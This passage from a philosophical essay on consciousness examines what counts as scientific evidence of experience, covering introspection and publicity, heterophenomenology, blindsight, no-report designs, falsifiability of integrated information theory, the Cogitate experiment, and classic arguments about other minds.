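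Deviatko concedes that treating the two views differently can be reasonable, since how much evidence we should demand for a theory depends on its drawbacks and risks. But Deviatko objects that physicalists rarely admit their own metaphysical assumptions, while dualists have to keep showing that their view is compatible with science. This may well describe philosophers' habits accurately, but asking for more evidence for a view with a low prior is not a double standard, as Aijaz and colleagues show. Physicalists still have to explain why dualism should have a lower prior than physicalism.

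Koksvik similarly complains that philosophers write as if interactionists had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, when the only reasonable standard is the balance of probabilities. Koksvik thinks this happens because physicalism gets much of its support by elimination. Philosophers reject interactionism because it conflicts with closure and epiphenomenalism because it is incredible, which leaves physicalism. This argument depends so heavily on closure that, Koksvik argues, we should not accept closure, even for the sake of argument, unless the evidence for it is very strong. Koksvik calls this the proportionality constraint.

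The balance of probabilities is the right standard when truth is the only aim, but it does not determine the probability we should start from. The reader whose probability for dualism rose from 10 to 25 per cent applied the standard correctly and still rejected dualism. The proportionality constraint makes sense as advice about which premises to check most carefully, since an error in closure would upset much of philosophy. But it is not a reason to think closure less probable, because a claim's importance has no bearing on whether it is true.

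Koksvik also assumes dualism, and asks only whether a dualist should be an interactionist. A convinced dualist has a reason to doubt closure, since the other responses to the exclusion argument are so unattractive. Someone who is undecided cannot use that reason, just as they cannot use physicalism as a reason to believe in closure. Both would do better to look at the evidence about neurons. Koksvik accepts that such evidence could refute interactionism. If neuroscientists could give a complete physical explanation of everything that happens in a person's brain, including what happened in Anna's when she cried out, interactionism would be false.

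## What scientific method admits as evidence of experience

Neuroscientists could in principle check whether every neuron in Anna's brain obeys the known laws of physics. Checking whether she is in pain is harder, because their instruments do not show the pain itself. If scientists may use only what any competent observer can check, they seem to have to exclude Anna's evidence, which is the best available. Some philosophers conclude that consciousness researchers need looser standards than other scientists. Others think these researchers can keep the ordinary standards and still use what Anna tells them.

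### The publicity norm

The standard is that scientific methods must be public. Piccinini (2010), in *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies*, calls a method public if different investigators can apply it to the same question and get the same data when they do. His example of a private method is one used by people who claim to see auras. The viewer puts someone against a white background, concentrates on the middle of their forehead for thirty seconds or more, and is supposed to see a coloured halo around them. Some people say they see it, but most who follow the instructions do not. Piccinini (2002) had argued in *Epistemic Divergence and the Publicity of Scientific Methods* that scientists who allowed private methods would risk giving different answers to the same question.

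The norm does not require anyone to repeat an observation. An astronomer may be the only person to see an event in the sky. Piccinini says other astronomers are still right to accept the report, because skilled observers would have recorded the same event if they had been watching. We have no such reason to trust the aura-watchers, who cannot teach their method to unbiased people.

Three claims about introspection cannot all be true:

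1. Scientific evidence can come only from public methods.
2. Introspection is not a public method.
3. Researchers on consciousness get scientific evidence from introspection.

Goldman (1997), in *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness*, rejects the first claim. Cognitive scientists regularly rely on their subjects' introspection, and Goldman thinks the norm should give way to this practice. He also rejects a weaker norm that lets scientists use a private method if they can publicly check its reliability. Piccinini rejects the second claim instead. Goldman treats the introspected event itself as a piece of evidence (quoted in the blog discussion *First-person Data vs. Sense Data*), whereas for Piccinini the observer is the scientist and the data are the information that scientists collect. If one neurologist asks Anna how much her hand hurts and she answers "seven out of ten", a second neurologist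 who asked her would get the same answer. Piccinini accepts that only Anna has her pain and that she knows about it more directly than anyone else, but he denies that this makes the data private.

This answers Goldman's main argument, but it makes the norm too easy to satisfy, since two investigators can also agree about what an aura-watcher told them. Anna's answers are better evidence than the aura-watcher's because they fit other facts, such as how badly her hand is burned and whether she has had an anaesthetic. But these checks assume that many people's reports of pain are roughly right, so they cannot show from scratch that introspection is reliable. Early makers of thermometers had a similar problem, since nobody could compare a thermometer with temperature itself. They made progress by comparing thermometers with one another and with what felt hot and cold. Reports of pain are harder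 to compare because investigators cannot give two people the same pain in the way they can put two thermometers in the same water.

The disagreement also affects how researchers should handle contradictory reports. In descriptive experience sampling, which the psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed, a beeper goes off at random moments and the subject writes down what she was experiencing just before. An investigator interviews her about it the next day, and subjects often contradict themselves. According to Piccinini, someone who thinks only the subject has access to the data can only discard the contradictory reports. Someone who thinks the reports are public data should treat them like inconsistent readings from an instrument, by asking further questions, looking for independent evidence and collecting more samples. Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel, who wrote a book about the method, care less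 about whether to call it first-person or third-person than about when to trust people's reports.

### A deadlock between laboratories

Psychologists had already found that introspection can go badly wrong as a laboratory method. In the early twentieth century Edward Titchener, who ran the psychology laboratory at Cornell, investigated thinking by training people to observe their own minds. He had studied in Leipzig under Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology. Titchener held that the mind contains only sensations, feelings and images. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edward B. Titchener*, he said that his general idea of a triangle was a flickering thing with two or three red angles on a dark green ground, and that when he thought of meaning he saw the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into something that looked like plastic.

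Oswald Külpe and his students in Würzburg, Germany, reported having thoughts without images. *Experience and Theory as Determinants of Attitudes toward Mental Representation* notes that Wundt and Titchener both disputed this, on different grounds. Neither side could show the other its evidence. People at Cornell, where Titchener worked, could not observe the thoughts of people in Würzburg, and they found images when they examined their own.

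In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It* (1913), the American psychologist John B. Watson blamed the method of introspection for psychologists' failure to reproduce each other's results. When physicists and chemists cannot reproduce a result, he wrote, they look for insensitive apparatus or impure chemicals, whereas introspective psychologists blamed the observer, whose introspection was "untrained". Watson predicted that unless psychologists gave up introspection, they would still be arguing two hundred years later about whether sounds have the quality of extension.

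We can state his complaint in terms of likelihood ratios. Suppose a laboratory trains its observers until they report images, and regards anyone who reports none as badly trained. Its observers will report images whether or not all thoughts contain them, so their reports are no evidence that all thoughts do. The same goes for a laboratory that trains people to notice imageless thoughts.

The disagreement may not have been about the data, however. *Imageless Thought* (2006), a blog post, describes a study by Christy Monson and Hurlburt, who argued that people in both camps had experiences that could fairly be called imageless thoughts. The psychologists who did not believe in such thoughts described them as thoughts that the subject could not analyse, or as images "too faint to describe". If Monson and Hurlburt are right, introspection was public in Piccinini's sense on this question, and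 the laboratories disagreed about how to interpret the reports. But the post's writer had not tested this history, and Hurlburt had a stake in it, because some of his own subjects report thoughts without images and he did not want psychologists to dismiss these reports over an old quarrel.

Watson's remedy was behaviourism, which made the prediction and control of behaviour the goal of psychology and dropped consciousness from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The American Response* counts the dispute over imageless thought as a prominent intellectual cause of the movement's rise, alongside social and institutional ones. That dispute was the only explicit example in Watson's article of what was wrong with psychology. Watson had once said that he used vivid images when designing apparatus, but he came to deny that there are images at all. His colleague Knight Dunlap's doubt that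 images are copies of sensations seems to have encouraged him, though Dunlap thought he had gone much too far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *European Responses*, some psychologists in Germany reacted to the same crisis by turning from the workings of the mind to people's motives and values.

*'Introspectionism' and the mythical origins of scientific psychology* (Costall, 2006) argues that the common textbook story, in which introspection ruled psychology until its failure brought in behaviourism, is largely a myth. Psychologists were already measuring reaction times and memory, the elaborate use of introspection was fairly new, and Wundt was one of the harshest critics of how Titchener and Külpe used it. On this account, the deadlock discredited one ambitious research programme but gives little reason to distrust simpler reports, such as that a patch of light looks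 red, on which different laboratories generally agree.

### What "I see red" is evidence of

Imagine that a man in a scanner looks at a tomato and says "I see red". Researchers who agree that he should be asked still disagree about what they have learned. Dennett (2003), in *Who's On First?*, distinguishes four things that one might take as the datum:

- (a) the man's experience;
- (b) his belief about his experience;
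- (c) the judgment in words that expresses this belief;
- (d) the sounds he makes.

In Dennett's method, a researcher starts with the sounds a subject makes, interprets them as statements, and interprets the statements as expressions of belief. Doing this for everything the subject says produces a catalogue of the subject's beliefs about their experience. The researcher leaves the question of whether these beliefs are true to a later theory. Dennett calls the method heterophenomenology, meaning the phenomenology (the description of experience) of another person.

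Dennett's method treats people rather oddly, as he admits. If you ran into his laboratory shouting that the building was on fire, he would write down that the subject believes the building is on fire and ask what that is like. But he thinks good psychologists already work this way. In the 1970s Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. People said they turned one object round in their minds. The researchers also measured how long the answers took and found that the time rose steadily with the angle, as if practised subjects were turning the image at about 60 degrees a second. Other psychologists then proposed different explanations of the same timings.

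Chalmers (2004), in *How Can We Construct a Science of Consciousness?*, goes one step further up the list and treats the man's experience of red as a datum in its own right. The researcher learns of it from his statement, much as a physicist accepts a colleague's account of a measurement instead of recording that the colleague made a noise. If the researcher has a specific reason to doubt the man's reliability, they suspend judgment. Chalmers concedes that nobody can directly test the assumption that other people have experiences and mostly report them correctly. He says physicists likewise cannot directly test their assumption that perception shows them an external world.

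Joseph Levine objected to Dennett that a theory must explain experiences themselves, and not just our judgments about them. Dennett replies that if someone has experiences without believing so, those experiences are as hidden from that person as from the researcher, so counting them as evidence gives nobody more data to use. If the person instead believes in experiences that he or she does not have, Dennett argues, the beliefs are what need explaining.

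The first answer is a good account of what researchers can use. The second leaves open the possibility that nobody has experiences, as a neutral method should, but it doesn't support illusionism. Recording only people's beliefs doesn't show that there is nothing else, just as recording only what people say about the weather doesn't show that there is no weather. Chalmers's method, by contrast, assumes phenomenal realism. This is reasonable for most purposes, but its results can't be used against an illusionist who rejects that assumption.

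Dennett places the burden of proof on anyone who says that third-person science cannot deal with consciousness. He challenges them to describe a worthwhile experiment that heterophenomenology, his third-person method, would forbid. He had put the same challenge to Max Velmans, whose rival method, critical phenomenology, accepts that first-person experience is real. In the abstract of *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*, Velmans contrasts this with Dennett's view that qualities such as redness and itchiness do not really exist. Chalmers conceded that both views permit the same experiments and said that they differ over how to interpret the results. So Dennett wins the challenge as he put it, but the challenge is about which experiments to run. A dualist can run all of Dennett's experiments and agree with all his records while believing that the records leave something out.

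Chalmers and Dennett seem to draw the line differently in one case. Chalmers thinks that Robinson Crusoe, alone with a brain scanner, could make considerable progress towards a science of consciousness by comparing the scans with his own experiences. Dennett calls this "lone-wolf autophenomenology" and says that it does not become science until somebody tests the results on other subjects. Crusoe's conviction that a certain brain state comes with a feeling of warmth would be a datum, but science could not assume it was true.

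The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela proposed a third approach, neurophenomenology, in the 1990s. He thought that ordinary subjects describe their experience too crudely, and that researchers should train them, drawing on the philosopher Edmund Husserl and on traditions of meditation. In this case the datum would be a skilled description of seeing red, together with a recording of the man's brain, and researchers would use each to refine their reading of the other. Lutz, Lachaux and colleagues tried this in 2002. They had a few trained people look for a three-dimensional shape that emerged from a pattern of dots and say after each trial how ready they had been for it. When the researchers sorted the trials by these descriptions, they found different patterns of synchronised electrical activity in the brain before the shape appeared, depending on whether people described themselves as ready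 or distracted.

| | Datum when the man says "I see red" | What researchers assume |
|---|---|---|
| Heterophenomenology | His belief that he sees red | That his words express beliefs |
| First-person data | His experience of red, known through his words | That he has experiences and usually reports them correctly |
| Neurophenomenology | A trained description of the experience, paired with a brain recording | That training makes descriptions better without putting theories into them |

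Titchener made the same assumption about training, and Chalmers warns that training may let theory corrupt the observations. Unlike Titchener, Lutz and colleagues could check reports against electrical activity in the brain, which did not depend on what the subjects had been taught to say. Varela also wanted experimenters to have first-hand knowledge of the experiences they study. Dennett replies that only a comparison with other experimenters could show whether this helps, and that the comparison would have to be neutral.

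### How reports sort brain activity

In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, known as D.B., who had lost the left half of his field of view after surgeons removed part of his visual cortex. He said he saw nothing there. When the researchers persuaded him to guess, he could point to spots of light and tell an X from an O far more accurately than chance, an ability they called blindsight.

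D.B.'s guesses show that his brain was still processing what was in front of him. Researchers call that processing unconscious because he said he saw nothing. If they had taken successful guessing as the sign of experience, they would have had to conclude from the same behaviour and the same brain that he saw the X without much of his visual cortex. They therefore relied on his reports, rather than on brain measurements, to decide which activity was conscious, and then looked for what his brain lacked.

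Chalmers describes the same procedure in research on healthy people. Psychologists compare cases in which people report seeing a word with cases in which they deny it, and find out what else differs. For example, people seem able to process the meaning of single words without awareness, but not the meaning of complex phrases. Researchers use the same sort of comparison to look for the neural correlates of consciousness, the smallest brain systems directly associated with consciousness.

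Researchers who rely on people's reports may misclassify brain activity as conscious or unconscious. Someone who has a faint, strange impression may say "I saw nothing" because it is not much like seeing. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that a person's answer depends partly on how much evidence they want before saying yes. The blindsight patient D.B. sometimes said he had a feeling that something was there. Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight is a degraded form of conscious vision. If he is right, researchers drew the boundary between conscious and unconscious vision in the wrong place, but Phillips still relies partly on what patients say.

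Reports cannot always show whether a person was conscious of something. If the word "cold" flashes on a screen and a pattern quickly covers it, people say that they saw no word, yet they are more likely to complete "fri" as "frigid" than as "fright". Dennett points out that they may never have been conscious of the word, or may have been conscious of it for an instant and then forgotten it. They cannot tell which. He thinks scientists might choose between these explanations with a theory that had succeeded elsewhere, for instance by showing that people can make certain discriminations only when they are conscious of what they are discriminating. Scientists would then be telling people something about those people's own experience. Such a theory would still have to start from the easy cases, where reports and everyday assumptions agree.

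### Doing without reports

When people report what they see, their brains also attend to it, remember it and prepare an answer. Brain activity that differs between reported and unreported pictures may therefore come from the reporting rather than the experience. Researchers have tried to separate the two with no-report designs, in which they infer what people are experiencing without asking them.

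In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different image, and people usually experience the two images in turn, though nothing on the screens changes. Nikos Logothetis trained monkeys to signal these switches with a bar and recorded from their neurons. As Chalmers reports, activity in the first visual area of the cortex mostly followed the images, while activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a later area, followed what the monkeys signalled. The monkeys' signals were still a kind of report. In 2014 Frässle, Sommer and colleagues removed the need for reports by using images that produced different eye movements or pupil sizes, so that they could tell from the eyes alone which image a person was seeing. Areas at the front of the brain were active when people pressed buttons to mark the switches, but much of this activity disappeared when they only watched, while activity in visual and parietal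 areas remained.

This suggests that some of the frontal activity in earlier studies came from reporting, but it does not show that frontal areas play no part in experience. Ned Block pointed out in 2019 that people who are not asked to report may still notice the switches and think about them, so the design does not isolate experience from thought. The design also still depends on reports, because Frässle and colleagues knew what the eye movements meant only by checking them against what people said they saw. A no-report design lets researchers stop asking once they have learned to read such signs. It works best where the signs and the reports have agreed, and it would not help in a case like D.B.'s, where the dispute is whether to believe the report or the other signs.

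### Whether a theory of consciousness can fail

A scientific theory should be falsifiable. Testing a theory of consciousness requires comparing what it implies about someone's experience with what researchers infer from that person's reports or behaviour. Two papers argue that this comparison is flawed in principle.

One is mainly about integrated information theory, or IIT, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. According to IIT, a system is conscious to the degree that its parts affect one another as a unified whole, and a network in which signals run only forwards has no consciousness at all. In *The unfolding argument* (2019), Doerig, Schurger and colleagues use a mathematical fact about networks. Suppose a network contains loops, so that its later activity feeds back into its earlier layers. If it runs for a limited number of steps, one can replace it with a network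 without loops that has a fresh copy of the layers for each step. The new network is much larger, but it gives the same output for every input. The argument then runs:

1. Researchers infer whether a system is conscious from its outputs, including its reports.
2. For every network with loops there is a network without loops that has the same outputs.
3. So no such evidence could show that one is conscious and the other is not.
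4. Researchers cannot use the internal wiring as evidence instead, because they are trying to find out which wiring matters.
5. IIT implies that the first may be conscious and the second is not.

If the second network's reports count as evidence, IIT is false. If they do not, Doerig and colleagues say, it is outside science.

Marius Usher replied in 2021 that the two networks would not really behave alike, because they might give the same final answers but differ in the timing of their activity and in how they respond to damage or alteration. Other defenders of IIT, Tononi's theory, reject the first step. The theory starts from features that each of us finds in our own experience, such as its unity, and asks what a physical system must be like to have them. On this view, we should test the theory on humans, whose reports we have reason to trust, and then apply it to systems we cannot test.

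Scientists accept what many theories imply about cases they cannot observe directly. Astronomers, for example, believe what physics implies about the centre of the Sun without going there. But a rival theory could agree with IIT about every human brain and disagree about the unfolded network, and no report would be evidence against it. We would have to choose the theory that extends the human findings more simply, and that choice is only as secure as the assumption that simplicity is a guide to truth.

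Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, generalise the problem. Let *i* stand for the internal facts about a system, such as its brain activity, and *r* for its reports. A theory T gives a predicted experience T(*i*), and researchers infer an experience R(*r*) from the reports. The theory fails if

T(*i*) ≠ R(*r*).

If internal facts and reports can vary independently, there will be a second system with the same reports *r* but different internal facts *i*′, for which the theory predicts a different experience. Since R(*r*) is one experience, it cannot match both T(*i*) and T(*i*′), so the theory is wrong about at least one of the systems. This would refute any substantial theory of how experience depends on the inside of a system. If instead the predictions depend strictly on the reports, as they would on the theory that seeing red is just being disposed to report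 seeing red, then T(*i*) and R(*r*) can never differ, and no experiment could refute the theory.

Kleiner and Hoel look for a middle ground between these extremes in theories where predictions and reports are connected but can still disagree. Predictions and reports seem to be related this way in humans. What Anna says depends on much of the activity that a theory would use to predict her pain, but she can lie, misspeak or fall silent. The first half of the dilemma is worrying mainly if we accept that reports are equally good evidence in any system that produces them. A researcher who trusts Anna's reports because she is human need not give the same trust to a machine built to produce the same words.

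The dilemma is no more of a problem for physicalists than for dualists. A dualist who believes that laws of nature link brain states to experiences also needs evidence of what those laws are, and will face the same difficulty with systems that give the same reports but differ internally.

### The Cogitate experiment

Researchers have tested a small part of some theories of consciousness on people. The Cogitate Consortium (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*, compared IIT with global neuronal workspace theory. According to the workspace theory, we become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain makes the information available to many other systems at once, such as those for memory and speech. Supporters of both theories helped design the study, and they agreed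 in advance on predictions that would tell the theories apart and on what each possible result would mean. Other researchers collected the data.

The consortium showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for half a second, one second or a second and a half. Participants had to press a button only for certain targets, so the researchers could examine many pictures that required no report. They measured brain activity in different groups with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which shows where it occurs, or magnetoencephalography, which shows its timing precisely. A smaller group were patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

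IIT's supporters predicted that the back of the brain would hold information about what people saw for as long as the picture stayed on the screen, with its areas synchronised throughout. Supporters of the workspace theory predicted that the front of the brain would also hold this information, with a burst of activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished.

The results matched some of each theory's predictions but not others. The researchers found information about the pictures in visual areas and in part of the frontal cortex. IIT's supporters correctly predicted that some areas at the back of the brain would stay active for as long as a picture was shown, but the lasting synchrony they also predicted was missing. The workspace theory's supporters correctly predicted brief synchrony between frontal and visual areas, but the burst of activity they expected when the picture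 vanished was generally absent, and the front of the brain held only limited information about some features of what people saw.

These results challenge both theories but refute neither. A defender of IIT could say that the electrodes covered too little of the back of the brain to pick up the synchrony. The strength of that reply depends on how likely the study was to detect the synchrony if it existed, just as the weight of a drug test that finds no harm depends on how likely it was to detect harm. The pictures were also always visible, so the study could not compare seeing a face with failing to see it, and some of the information it detected may have been unconscious.

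The dispute over whether IIT is science broke out after the consortium presented early results in 2023. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. They objected that news reports had presented it as a leading theory that had passed a test, when in their view the experiments had not tested its central claims. They also objected to its implications, for instance that some simple, inactive systems would be conscious. In 2025 *Nature Neuroscience* published a longer statement of the critics' case and a reply by Tononi and colleagues, who said the critics were assuming that consciousness is a matter of what a system computes.

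The critics are right that the experiment did not test IIT's claim about which physical structures are conscious, the same claim that the unfolding argument is directed against. But that makes the claim untested rather than unscientific. The theory's supporters also committed themselves to a prediction about synchrony that failed, whereas people who claim to see auras do not usually make predictions that can fail. Implausible consequences are evidence against a theory, but they do not show that it is unscientific.

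Success for either theory would not have embarrassed a dualist, since correlations between brain states and experiences are compatible with dualism, as McLaughlin granted.

### Method and doctrine

Scientists accept only public evidence, but this does not commit them to physicalism, because public evidence need not be about physical things. A method is public if different people can use it and get the same data, whatever the data are about. If many researchers ask Anna about her pain and get the same answer, they have learned something about her pain, whether or not pain is physical.

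People use the word "naturalism" for both a method and a doctrine, which makes the two easy to confuse. In his encyclopedia article on naturalism, Papineau separates the view that reality contains nothing supernatural from the view that philosophers should work in much the same way as scientists. Physicalism is a stricter form of the first view. A philosopher can accept the second view without being a physicalist, as Chalmers does. He calls his position naturalistic dualism because he thinks experience is nonphysical but still part of nature, and obeys laws that scientists can look for.

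Chalmers thinks these laws would not reduce experience to anything else, because facts about how things are arranged and how they change explain only more facts of the same kind. A type-A physicalist denies that this leaves experience unexplained. Chalmers can defend his science without winning that argument, because he thinks researchers can look for principles connecting brain processes with experiences without deciding whether the principles are identities or basic laws. Watson, who wanted psychologists to stop talking about consciousness, was just as neutral in this respect. He said the mind-body problem affects neither the choice of research problems nor their solutions, and he wanted his students to know as little about it as physics students do.

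Costall argues that Watson was less neutral than he supposed. Watson treated behaviour as bare movement, without purpose or meaning, and Costall argues that later psychologists kept this idea when they brought the mind back into psychology. They then had to infer feelings and intentions from movements that had no logical connection with them. Costall calls this a dualism of method, in people who would be outraged to be called dualists. A thorough physicalist can hold it, because it doesn't require believing that experience is non-physical. But it may explain why Anna's cry can look like poor evidence for her pain, since someone who first describes the cry as moving air must then infer the pain from the air.

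A physicalist can still appeal to what scientists have found, as Papineau does when he argues for causal closure from the study of nerve cells. Those findings could have been different. If physiologists had found that neurons regularly did things no physical force explained, they would have done so by the same methods, and would have had to keep using them to learn what was responsible.

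## Inferring another's experience from words, behaviour and brains

Researchers who ask Anna how much her hand hurts assume that she feels something. Hardly anyone doubts this, but it is hard to say what would prove it to someone who did. A proof would need a test that is positive when a person has experience and negative when they have none. A machine that printed "conscious" for everything would never miss an experience, but its result for Anna would be no evidence that she feels anything, because it would print the same for a rock. A machine that never printed "conscious" would be right about rocks but would miss Anna's experience.

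We would also need a reason to think a test meets both requirements. A pharmacologist can measure a toxicity test's error rate by trying it on drugs already known to be toxic or safe. We can't check a test for experience this way, because nobody has a collection of beings known to have or lack experience. Each of us is sure of one positive case, our own, but has never observed a negative case from the inside, since you cannot notice that you are having no experience.

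### Why Anna's certainty does not reach the neurologist

We can usually pass on what we know by telling people. If Anna phones from Munich to say that it is raining there, the neurologist learns that it is raining. He knows that people can see rain and seldom invent it, and he could go and look. When she says that her hand hurts, he can rely on her in much the same way, as long as he already believes that she can feel pain. Her words cannot establish that she can, because a being that talked exactly as she does but felt nothing would say the same. However certain Anna is, he has only her words, behaviour and brain activity to go on.

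The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* mentions a recent suggestion that testimony is a basic source of knowledge about other people's minds, which would let the neurologist simply take Anna's word. This might explain how he knows she is in pain, but it would not help him persuade a colleague who doubts that she feels anything.

The British philosopher A. J. Ayer argued that even telepathy would not give us direct knowledge of another mind. If the neurologist came to feel a pain just like Anna's, it would be his own pain, and he would still need a reason to think that she had one too. Ayer concluded that "telepathy is no better than the telephone". He contrasted this limit with our ignorance of the past. We missed Caesar's murder because we happened to be born too late, but it is no accident that the neurologist is not Anna.

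### How much a report is worth

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Suppose you meet a being you know so little about that you give it a 50 per cent chance of having experience, and it tells you, "I have experience." How much you should learn from this depends on how likely it would be to say so if it had none:

| Chance of the report if it has experience | Chance of the report if it has none | Chance of experience after the report | Chance of experience if it makes no report |
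|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

In the top row the likelihood ratio is 95 to 95, so the report doesn't change the odds, even if it is repeated a thousand times. In the bottom row the ratio is 95 to 5, which turns even odds into 19 to 1. There the report comes close to proof, and silence would be equally good evidence that the being has no experience.

So we need to know how often the being would make the report if it felt nothing, which depends on why it might feel nothing. If a good anaesthetic had numbed Anna's hand, she would rarely complain of pain in it, so her complaint is strong evidence that it hurts. But her zombie twin would complain exactly as often as she does, so the complaint is no evidence that she isn't a zombie. The philosopher Anita Avramides distinguishes a thin problem, everyday uncertainty about what someone feels, from a thick one,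 doubt about whether anyone else feels anything. Reports and scans help only with the thin problem.

A zombie is, by definition, physically the same as a conscious person, so no test of words, behaviour or brains could tell them apart. We need not be undecided about whether Anna is one, though. The evidence is equally probable either way, so it leaves our prior probability unchanged, and most people think that probability is tiny. They expect anyone who suggests that she might really be a zombie to give a reason. The dualist's claim that zombies are possible doesn't carry this burden, because it doesn't imply that any exist. But it is fair to ask why the prior should be tiny, and the classic arguments about other minds are attempts to answer that.

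### Reasoning from one's own case

In 1865 John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version of the argument from analogy. He was answering Thomas Reid, who had argued that the philosophy Descartes began leads to solipsism, the view that I am alone in the universe. Mill noticed that in himself a bodily change was regularly followed by a feeling and then by certain behaviour. In other people he could observe only the bodily change and the behaviour. Because he knew that in his own case the first led to the second only through the feeling, he concluded that other people have feelings too. He compared this to Newton's reasoning that the force that keeps the planets in their orbits also makes an apple fall.

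The usual objection is that Mill generalised from a single case. Philosophy Talk's *The Problem of Other Minds* imagines seeing a box of Kleenex on the front seat of one of two hundred similar cars on a freeway and inferring that each of the others has one too, which is a very weak inference. Ayer replied that we each observe countless cases, because we have many feelings in many situations. But all of these cases come from one person, and looking into the same car every morning would not tell you much about the other cars.

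Alec Hyslop, who defends the argument, gives a better reply based on the principle that similar causes have similar effects. If states of my body cause my feelings, then similar states of other people's bodies should cause similar feelings in them. He warns against assuming that similar behaviour must have similar causes, since other people's behaviour might have purely physical causes.

Whether one case is enough depends on what we are generalising about. A chemist who has measured the melting point of one pure sample of a new compound can predict it for every other sample, because samples of a compound do not differ in ways that affect it. Looking inside one car, however, tells us little about what other owners leave on their seats. If pain depends on the nervous system in a lawful way, the pain the neurologist feels from a burn is a good guide to what Anna feels from hers, because their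 nervous systems are so alike. Both realist physicalists and most dualists accept this dependence, partly because it is simpler to suppose that pain depends on the brain in the same way in everyone.

Some critics object that nobody can check the conclusion even in principle. Hyslop and Frank Jackson suggested in 1972 that this might not matter, because nobody can refute the conclusion either. This is a weak defence, since the lack of a refutation supports a claim only if somebody could have found one. A better defence is that the argument was never meant to give certainty. It is strongest for adults, still strong for babies and weaker for octopuses, and it hardly applies to a computer program, which works very differently from a brain.

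### Experience as the best explanation

Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that we can infer that others have minds without relying so heavily on our own case. Physicists believe in electrons, which they cannot see, because electrons best explain what they can see. In the same way, he thought, the best explanation of what other people do is that they have minds like ours. He found the rival explanations implausible, which were that God controls other people like puppets, that I am the only person whose behaviour has mental causes, or that other people's mental states are completely different from mine. He also thought his argument could show that animals have minds even if their behaviour is unlike ours.

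Andrew Melnyk objected that behaviour alone isn't enough to make us believe in other minds. Someone who had never felt anything would have no reason to explain why Anna pulled her hand off the stove and cried out by supposing that she felt something. We think of pain because, when we have burned ourselves, we have felt pain and it has made us cry out.

Epiphenomenalists cannot use Pargetter's argument, because they think Anna's pain does not cause any of her behaviour. They can still use Hyslop's principle and argue that brains like ours produce experiences like ours. So people who agree that Anna is in pain may have to defend this belief in different ways, depending on what they think pain is.

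### The beetle in the box

All these arguments assume that I learn what pain is from my own case and then ask whether other people have it. Wittgenstein attacked this assumption in *Philosophical Investigations*, Sec. 293, asking how anyone could "generalize the one case so irresponsibly". He imagined a community in which everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone says they know what a beetle is only by looking at their own. The boxes might contain quite different things, something that constantly changed, or nothing at all. If the word "beetle" had a use in their language, it could not be as the name of the thing in the box, because the contents would make no difference to how people used the word.

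Wittgenstein says that *if* we think of "pain" as the name of a private object, the object becomes irrelevant. Since Anna's pain is plainly relevant when we talk about it, he thinks we should stop thinking of the word that way. People sometimes misread him as saying that pain does not exist or does not matter.

In notes he dictated to students in the 1930s, Wittgenstein distinguished criteria from symptoms. A doctor might define angina as an inflammation caused by a certain bacillus. Finding the bacillus would then be a criterion of angina, while an inflamed throat would be only a symptom, something experience has taught us goes with the bacillus. We learn the word "toothache" partly from people who hold their cheeks. If we then noticed that these people also had a red patch on the cheek, the patch would be a symptom, and we could justify relying on it by citing the correlation. But if someone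 asked how we know that holding the cheek goes with toothache, we would have no further correlation to cite. He says that at this point we have reached conventions about the use of words.

If pain behaviour is a criterion for pain, the neurologist does not need a theory to get from Anna's cry to her pain. The philosopher Crispin Wright thinks criteria give us a reasonable claim that someone is in pain, unless we know of something that defeats it. This puts the burden on the doubter to point to something specific, such as that Anna is rehearsing a play. Wright admits that this leaves room for scepticism, because the claim might still be false.

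Anna's zombie twin would meet every behavioural criterion of pain. If meeting the criteria guarantees pain, zombies are impossible, and a dualist will want an argument for that claim. If it does not, meeting the criteria can make it reasonable to say that someone is in pain but cannot prove that they are. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor objected in 1965 that we do not have to choose between criteria and symptoms. Children may learn a whole system for explaining what people do in terms of what they think and feel, and we may be justified in trusting that system because it is simple and predicts well. This is again an inference to the best explanation. Wittgenstein seems right that we don't first learn the word "pain" privately and then wonder whether to apply it to others, but how we learned the word doesn't settle what is true of those we apply it to.

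### Seeing that someone is in pain

Max Scheler, a German philosopher, thought that we are directly aware of another person's joy in their laughter and of their shame in their blushes. John McDowell similarly says that one can "literally perceive" in someone's face that they are in pain. McDowell accepts that people can fool us by pretending, and that a good performance may look just like real pain. But he thinks we have better grounds for our belief when the pain is real than when it is faked. On his view, when Anna's face expresses pain, the neurologist who sees it knows that she is in pain, even though an actor could have fooled him.

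Fred Dretske says that we can see *that* a metal rod is hot without seeing the heat, and see *that* Tom is angry without seeing the anger. Sally sees that Tom is angry only if, in the circumstances, he would not look angry to her unless he was. This requirement makes Dretske's version easier to compare with a test, which should also come out negative when the state is absent. Tom's wife may meet this requirement when a stranger would not, because she knows how he looks when he is only tired. Dretske does not think we can know in this way that Tom has a mind at all, and says we presuppose it.

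The direct perception view fits ordinary life better than Mill's argument does, since few people infer that a screaming child is upset. It may also explain how the neurologist can know about Anna's pain without being able to prove it. But it cannot settle a dispute. If two people look at the same lobster in a pot, and one says she can see it suffering while the other sees only a reflex, each may think the other has misperceived, and they need evidence that both accept.

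### Patients, babies and animals

In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues studied a young woman who had been unresponsive since a road accident five months earlier and had been diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. They asked her, in a brain scanner, to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Her brain activity changed with the instructions in the same way as that of healthy volunteers. This is strong evidence that she understood the instructions and chose to follow them, and most people would conclude that she was conscious. The researchers could interpret her scan because they already knew how the volunteers' brains responded when they imagined the same things.

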